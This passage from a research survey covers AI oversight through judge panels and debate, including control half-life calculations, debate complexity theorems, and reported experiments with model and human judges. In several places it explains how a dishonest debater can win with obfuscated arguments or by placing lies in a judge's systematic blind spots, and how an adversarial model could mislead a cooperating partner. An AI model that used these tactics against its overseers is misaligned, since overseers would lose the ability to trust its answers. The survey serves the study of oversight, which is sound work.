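Current models seem to be closer to that extreme than developers would like. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

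9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would equal only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Some questions are matters of opinion, which may explain part of the shortfall, but the models' errors were correlated far more than the difficulty of the questions could explain.

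Mixing strong and weak overseers helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier models, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each scored 93.3% alone. The weak models added independent evidence but also many more mistakes.

All of these studies measured honest errors, whereas an attacker could aim for a blind spot that the whole panel shares.

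### Running the chain again and again

Developers will need to oversee more than one system. Engels and colleagues therefore extend the calculation to a chain that runs at regular intervals, where a single failure means losing control for good. They call the probability of failure in one run the Compton constant, after the story that the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the chance of the first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere. If this probability is p and the interval between runs is τ, the chance of still having control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The half-life, after which that chance has fallen to 50%, is

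t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If a chain fails 1% of the time and runs once a month, its half-life is 69 months, or a little under six years. Running it half as often would double the half-life, and halving the risk per run would have almost exactly the same effect. The formula assumes that the failure probability p stays the same. If each run has to control a more capable system, starting from the same human overseers, p will probably rise and shorten the half-life.

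## What can a weak judge decide, in theory, when two strong debaters oppose each other?

In the 2025 experiments, even the best chain of judges in the Debate game did only slightly better than chance against a much stronger model. That result comes from particular models and rules. Theorists ask how much a weak judge could decide if the rules were well designed and both debaters played as well as possible.

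Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A liar has to defend everything the lie depends on, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters must stick to one line of argument, and one who switches loses, so the judge never has to weigh other considerations such as beaches and weather.

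### Debate and PSPACE

Whether the claim is true of human judges is an empirical question, but Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised version. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge that can run any polynomial-time algorithm can decide every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. A counter with only 100 bits of memory can run through 2¹⁰⁰ values, so PSPACE includes counting huge collections of objects one by one. It also includes finding perfect play in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves.

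The proof adds one round at a time. Without debaters, the judge can decide only the problems in P. With one debater, who supplies a certificate, it can decide those in NP. A second debater who may reply lets the judge answer questions of the form "is there a move that no reply can defeat?", and every further round adds another move or reply. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written in this form with polynomially many rounds.

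### Finding one false number among 1,024

A simpler case shows how the judge saves work. Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to 51,200, but the proposer claims that the total is 51,300. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The proposer must give a total for each half of the ledger, say 25,700 and 25,600. The judge checks that these add up to 51,300.
2. The critic picks a half whose total is false, here the first.
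3. The proposer splits that half into two quarters with their own totals, and the critic again picks a false one.
4. After ten rounds, a single entry is left. The proposer claims it is 150, the judge looks it up, and it is 50.

The proposer can't hide a false total by choosing the subtotals cleverly, because if the two halves add up to a false total, at least one half must be false too. The critic can't defeat an honest proposer, because every entry the critic can reach is correct. The judge does ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions, and doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to some limit.

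The method works because the task splits into parts, and the judge can easily check that the parts imply the whole. Some tasks don't split this way, such as Irving and colleagues' example of a simulation with random noise. A dishonest debater could choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is very improbable, and a judge who checked each step would find nothing wrong.

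The critic must also be able to locate the error. If the critic knows that the total is false, perhaps because the bank has confirmed the real one, but can't tell which half is false, it has to guess. When only one entry is false, ten guesses lead to it once in 1,024 debates. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming perfect debaters. In practice, a proposer much stronger than the critic may tell lies that the critic can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest having the same model play both sides.

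Finally, the judge has to be right about the last entry. If the judge misreads it, the previous ten rounds were useless.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate, counting bits of both the question and what the debaters write. The paper bounds this number using circuits made of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both are 1. If a circuit of s gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a million gates (2²⁰), that is at most 23 bits.

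The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Suppose the proposer claims that the circuit's output is 0. It writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits for a million gates, then the proposer's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. From these 3 bits, the judge can tell whether the proposer computed the gate correctly.

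If the output is 0, an honest proposer makes no mistakes, so the critic has nothing to point to. If the output is 1, the proposer must either write 1 at the final gate, which the critic can point out, or make a mistake at some gate, because the final value is correct whenever every gate's value follows from its inputs.

The bound is close to the best possible. If an answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. In their proof, the proposer also writes out the judge's calculation, so the judge only has to check the step that the critic disputes.

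This result helps a judge who has little time, but not one who is unreliable. If the judge misreads each bit 1% of the time, at least one of the 23 will be wrong in about 21% of debates. The theorem also assumes debaters of unlimited ability, who can always find the faulty gate. Finally, counting bits can understate the work of a human judge, since deciding whether a paragraph is misleading yields only a yes or a no but may take an hour.

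### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater with a modest amount of computation can beat a dishonest one with far more. In their doubly-efficient debate, the proposer writes out a complete argument, step by step, and the critic points to a step that a person would reject. The judge asks people only about that step. An honest critic does little more work than reading the argument once. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest proposer, because whether people accept a step doesn't depend on how the proposer found it.

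The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- An argument for the right answer must exist that people could check in full if they had enough time, and it can't be astronomically long.
- The debaters must be able to predict accurately what people would say about any step.
- If people's judgements vary, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to small changes in them.

One example of the method is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer works through a plan and excludes one study, estimating that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. The proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

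Their protocol also deals with adversarial noise. Wherever the argument needs a random choice, each debater contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol keeps the fractional part of their sum. If either number is truly random, so is the result. Each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy of the opponent that can't see the rest of the debate, so neither can adjust its number to control the result. Researchers call this use of copies cross-examination too. It can also expose a debater who changes the meaning of an earlier statement, because a copy saved at the time can be questioned about what the statement meant.

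The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large because it grows with the square of a sensitivity constant K. If nobody's probability of accepting a step changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of reaching the conclusion changes by less than K points. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step, because the judge has to detect differences of about a sixth of a percentage point. A better analysis would probably reduce this number a lot, and the researchers' computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

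Writing everything down is the larger burden. To defend a big change to a program, the proposer would have to document how and why every part of the code works. The halving game needs no such document, because the debaters explain only the parts they disagree about.

### Obfuscated arguments

The halving game works only if the critic can find the false half. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the critic to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step contains the error.

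In an example from factoring, N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, so it must have a factor between 2 and its square root. The proposer claims that N is prime and splits the claim into two statements, that the lower half of this range contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. The critic knows that one statement is false but not which. A critic who could always pick the half containing the factor would find it after about 1,000 rounds of splitting, and nobody knows a way to factor such numbers that quickly.

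Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge why testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They worried more about physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and these looked much like honest ones. They had laid out less than half of one honest argument, and it already contained about 30 sub-claims. The debaters' biggest disagreement on any basic statement was whether it was almost 100% or 96% certain. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

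No simple rule for the judge solves this. If the judge accepts the objection "there is an error somewhere, but I can't find it", a dishonest critic can defeat every long honest argument, but if the judge ignores such objections, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. Checking steps at random works only for arguments that are short or have many errors. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 50 at random finds it 5% of the time.

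Barnes and Christiano give examples rather than success rates, so they don't show how common the problem would be. Their results still undermine the simplest reading of the PSPACE theorem. They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many errors to make the conclusion false.

### Prover-estimator debate

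*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities instead of finding the error. The proposer, now called the prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
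2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol works out what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
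5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new figures.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator rates the claim as false and each sub-claim as 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. It can pick a sub-claim and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and the prover gains 0.1 points, but otherwise it loses 0.9. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing from the argument that defeated the critic in the halving game.

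Under this protocol, an estimator can also use vague doubts against honest arguments. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, and a dishonest estimator gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong. Each estimate is nearly right, but together they are consistent with the proof certainly containing an error. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, so ρ is 100 for the 100-step proof.

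Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence do much better. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The software counterpart is a test suite so thorough that no single test matters much.

Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect at least a certain positive payoff, whatever the estimator does. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the average payoff close to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so the prover's best way to earn more is to answer more questions correctly. The second guarantee doesn't require stability,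 so when no stable argument exists, the protocol tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones.

However, the estimator may need far more computing power than "comparable" suggests. The bound on its work contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, not to each one, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. The July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error in an earlier version's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

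The protocol keeps debaters from benefiting from obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't give the judge a way to verify a true claim whose only known proof is a long chain of steps. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean and using debate only for claims that depend on less exact evidence. That seems sensible, since a proof assistant's kernel can check long chains of formal steps.

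### Checking a random part of a stable argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. The critic uses a standard calculation to find how sensitive the conclusion is and how often to pick each sub-claim, and never has to know which ones are false.

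Suppose the proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and the assumption is justified if at least 50 do. If it isn't justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are lies, and a claim picked at random has a 26% chance of being one. If the proposer instead claims that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, there may be only one lie, and the chance of picking it at random is 2%. The critic can reject this second argument as too sensitive, because a single lie can change its conclusion.

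In a longer debate, each sub-claim may itself rest on 99 others. With three levels, one debate catches a false claim about 1.7% of the time, so 174 debates catch it at least 95% of the time. Those debates need 174 human judgements, one at the end of each, whereas checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000. If the proposer could rely on bare majorities, 50 of the 99 sub-claims at each level, a single debate might catch the false claim only once in 125,000 times.

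This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. That should make training easier, because neither debater has to learn a strategy tailored to its current opponent.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without new assumptions. If the best argument for a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so debaters can ask people questions but can't inspect how they reach their answers. For a chain in which every step must be right, ρ equals the number of steps, so random checking has no advantage over checking everything. The obfuscated arguments problem therefore has a solution for stable arguments,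 but for fragile ones it looks like a real limit rather than a flaw in earlier protocols.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI symposium, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from the QuALITY reading test. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B, and also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned to match these judges' verdicts on the sub-claims, and they trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

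Neither role learned much. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero. Guan and Hou compare the theory's assumptions with what they observed:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors varied widely and didn't shrink consistently |
| The prover's arguments are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
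| Each side adapts to the other | The prover hardly changed from its starting point |
| The judge is reliable at the bottom | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theorem don't automatically produce a strategy that models can learn, and they describe the failures as structural rather than a result of scale. Their evidence that the failures are structural is weak. They updated the prover only once every five rounds of training, and the small model trained for at most 100 rounds, so it had at most about 20 updates. The prover had barely changed by then, so the experiment can't show what strategy the game's incentives would eventually produce. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and Guan and Hou themselves list model size among the likely causes of the failure.

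The paper didn't test obfuscated arguments, and it states that its results don't refute the theory. Its most useful finding is probably that these models mostly couldn't split a claim into sub-claims that imply it, even on reading questions, although theorists assume that the prover can. Stronger models would do better, but someone would still have to check that the sub-claims support the claim.

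### Judges who make mistakes

All of these theorems assume that the judge's final answers are right, or at least right on average. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They suggest that debate would work with a judge above some threshold of competence, but nobody knows whether people are above it.

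Systematic errors can be much worse than random ones. Suppose the judge in the ledger example misreads 1% of entries. If the errors are random, a lie gets through 1% of the time, and asking several judges reduces this further. But if the judge always misreads the same ten entries, a proposer that knows which ones can put its lie in one of them and win every time, because the judge will accept the false entry even when the critic points to it.

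A jury, like a panel of AI overseers, helps only against errors its members don't share. Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well. They also suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably, which would help even when everyone makes the same mistake.

Stable arguments also offer some protection against shared blind spots. In the example with 99 papers, a false claim needs at least 17 lies. If the judge is wrong about five of the papers, at least 12 lies are still detectable, and a random pick finds one 18% of the time instead of 26%. But the protection weakens as debates get deeper. With three levels, the proposer needs 17³, or 4,913, false statements at the bottom, which is only about 0.5% of the total. A proposer that chooses how to split its claims might be able to confine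 these false statements to questions that people get wrong.

A judge can also go wrong before the debate ends. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses debates in which the debaters reveal relevant facts one at a time. In some of them, the judge is confident after every round but keeps switching sides, so the verdict depends on who speaks last. In others, a dishonest debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. In another case, the best strategy is to answer with a probability of one half, which is wrong, unless one debater can reveal all the facts alone. This happens when the question is whether a total is odd or even, because a judge who knows all the numbers but one still finds both answers equally likely.

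Developers can detect some of these failures by asking judges for their opinion after each statement and checking whether it settles, as Irving and colleagues recommend. A systematic error is harder to notice, because a judge with a blind spot may settle firmly on the wrong answer. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when human judgement is wrong on some limited set of questions. The 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper still lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

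## When does debate help a weaker judge in practice?

Experimenters test debate by showing debates to ordinary people and models and counting the correct verdicts. In the experiments below, nobody trained a model on those verdicts, so the debaters could not learn a particular judge's weaknesses.

### Debates about a hidden text

Debate's first clear successes came from reading tests in which only the debaters could see the story. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human. When GPT-4 argued instead, the two did equally well. Debater skill seemed to matter because the honest side needs it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation.

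Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4 Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech.

| Accuracy without the text, 2024 | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

In experiments that varied how persuasive the models were, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is a good sign for debate, because greater skill at persuasion helped the overseer as long as both sides had it.

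These debates also relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. A judge that could read the text scored 92.5%, compared with 76% for a judge that relied on debate. So debate helped partly by finding the relevant passages for a judge who could understand them.

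When Kenton and colleagues gave judges access to all the information in a 2024 study, most of the benefit of debate disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

The hidden-text results therefore apply mainly to overseers who are weaker because they lack evidence, for example when an AI agent has produced more logs than anyone has time to read. They provide little evidence about whether debate helps a reviewer who can see all the material but can't understand it.

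### Five pairs of models

In their May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

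The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving nearly the same verdict every time. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for correct answers. For wrong answers, recall is the share of them that the judge rejected, and precision is the share of its rejections that were justified. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either share is low. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 out of 100.

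| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

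Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings. It made no measurable difference on the other two, though a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points remains possible. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain on the first pairing fell to 7 points.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers than they did with consultancy and rejected about as many correct ones. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Unlike the other judges, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve when it saw only the answer, and a critique made it much more willing to accept them.

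### A critic who knows more, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at checking answers. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn. Every debater was better at checking answers than at solving the problems, including the two whose critiques made no difference, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

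To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts. The successful judges worked through the answer themselves in 78–100% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. The small Qwen judge's rate also fell, from 61–67% to 25–53%. Seeing a critique apparently led these judges to summarise the dispute instead of investigating it.

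The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings included the most capable models, and both pairings tested on puzzles succeeded. The critic's advantage over the judge is a plausible explanation, but with only five pairings, general ability or the type of task could account for much of the pattern. Each judge also came from the same developer as its debater, and models from the same family may share blind spots or follow each other's arguments unusually easily.

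A second experiment supports the first condition more directly. It used the same programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, but with that model as the judge instead of the smaller one. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but the debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the better judge could already find most of what the critic pointed out. The weaker judge with one critique (84.6) did better than the stronger judge without one (80.1).

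It is less clear that the judges were really checking. On the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal concede in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026 update) that much of this was probably "rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions. But a judge that works through an answer can still follow the critic to the same mistake.

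Following a better-informed critic is useful if the critic is honest. Here, the critic could agree with the proposer, and nobody instructed either to lie. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this sounded like a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that their format is non-adversarial. The results are good evidence that a strong model's honest criticism can improve a weaker model's verdicts, but much weaker evidence that the weaker model could resist a critic trying to mislead it.

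### One critique is usually enough

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94–99% of cases on the successful pairings, judges who read only the answer and one critique reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. Developers who want a single verdict per answer could therefore skip the later rounds to save computation.

Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions between rounds didn't help. In theory, debate gets its power from extra rounds, because each one narrows the dispute, as in the ledger example. No rule in these experiments forced the debaters to narrow the dispute, so later speeches could repeat earlier arguments. The results therefore provide little evidence about what many rounds could achieve under stricter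 rules.

### How much depends on the baseline

Debate can outscore consultancy because debate helped or because consultancy did harm. The original judge prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence of its answer and to work through an example themselves. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the first pairing, the consultancy score rose by 8 points and the debate score by only 1. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that lowered the consultancy score.

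The June 2026 update added competition mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of model pair and subject. But on mathematics, judges often did worse with consultancy than with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with debate, 68.2 with consultancy and 75.0 with the answer alone, so debate's advantage disappears against the simpler baseline. For the larger Qwen pair, debate was 15.5 points ahead of consultancy but only 4.9 ahead of the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that a long one-sided defence made judges agree with wrong answers more often.

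The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. When half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 40, although both are guessing. Since consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate could score higher even if it didn't help them judge better. The researchers calculated that this effect accounted for about 1 point on the larger Qwen pair's programming problems. Balanced accuracy, which gives every random judge 50%, showed gains of 13 to 14 points on the three successful pairings and almost none on the other two, so the original result doesn't depend on the choice of score.

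### Human judges

In an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

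The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate condition, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy condition. Judging from the percentages, each of these groups probably had only 80 to 90 people. At that size, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started lower.

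Another group of judges read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they discussed it with each other. That change wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests, but it is some evidence that debate helped. Across both groups, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

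The debates helped, but judges still picked the false statement in about two in five cases. An overseer with that error rate would need many more safeguards before anyone relied on it.

The researchers also tested whether judges' new beliefs carried over to a related question that the debate hadn't discussed. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

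An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), also looked at people with strong prior beliefs. They judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both mainstream and sceptical judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, although mainstream judges benefited more. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate (20.0% against 9.9%).

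### Model judges and their starting knowledge

Model judges gave mixed results in the October 2026 study.

| Model judge, 2026 | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma-3-4B's fall were significant. Gemma-3-4B fell to about chance, so it seems to have been unable to use the arguments at all.

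The contrast between models and people is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote a mixture of true and false beliefs into the models' instructions, so that the models would start with some of each, as the people did. Accuracy then started near 50%, and debate raised it by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o. The other three large models hardly changed. But each model had instructions both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it saw good reasons, so the experiment may have measured how each model resolved that conflict.

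Neither version of the experiment compares people with models that don't know the answer. A fairer test would use events after the models' training, so neither kind of judge could know the facts.

### Panels of judges

When the researchers also combined the human judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study.

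Part of this gain comes from voting. The debate raised individual judges' accuracy from just below 50% to around 61%, and voting magnified the increase, as it does for the villagers in Mafia. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members if they are right less than half of the time, so a panel helps only once its members do better than chance.

Discussion among people added nothing. Accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

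The effect of discussion depended on which models were on the panel. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after discussion, while a mixed panel of seven models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, minority judges with the correct view gave it up more often than minority judges with the wrong view corrected it. In mixed panels, the opposite was true. However, Carro and colleagues also gave the members of mixed panels different personas, so they can't tell whether the improvement came from the different models or the different personas.

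Forcing three identical models to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Larger panels didn't help either, as one would expect if copies of a model mostly share their errors. In these results, the safest way to use a panel is to have the judges vote separately.

### When the model is usually right

Many debate experiments assign the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a strong model is right much more often, and a judge who just agrees with it will score well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 192 people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading them gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got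 wrong.

In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chat assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Much of the original success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

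Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2024 when they let the model choose which answer to defend. Judges accepted correct answers a little more often in consultancy than in debate, but rejected wrong ones far more often in debate. On the reading tasks, where the model chose correctly 88% of the time, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy.

An invented example shows why an overseer might still prefer debate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. With consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With debate, the judge accepts 85% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Consultancy gives higher accuracy, 87.5% against 82.5%, but the debate judge catches three times as many errors. Consultancy is the better choice if the errors are harmless, but debate is probably better if some are attacks, because the judge catches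 more errors, which average accuracy doesn't show.

### Cooperation instead of debate

A debater has to keep defending its answer even if it realises that the answer is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues let strong models change their answers. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two different models disagreed. In the cooperative protocol, the two models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and each could adopt the other's answer. In debate, both had to defend their original answers. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

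| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models' arguments, without interaction | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, so a judge picking between their answers at random would score about 50%. Judges did no better than that with debate but did better with cooperation. However, a judge who always trusted the better model would have scored 64.6%.

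The cooperative protocol would have produced similar results without a judge, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted their shared answer almost every time. The protocol therefore measures how well two honest models can settle a disagreement. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are mostly honest and acknowledge that an adversarial model would be a problem for both protocols. Cooperation gives such a model an extra opportunity, because if it persuades its partner, nobody is left to object to its answer.

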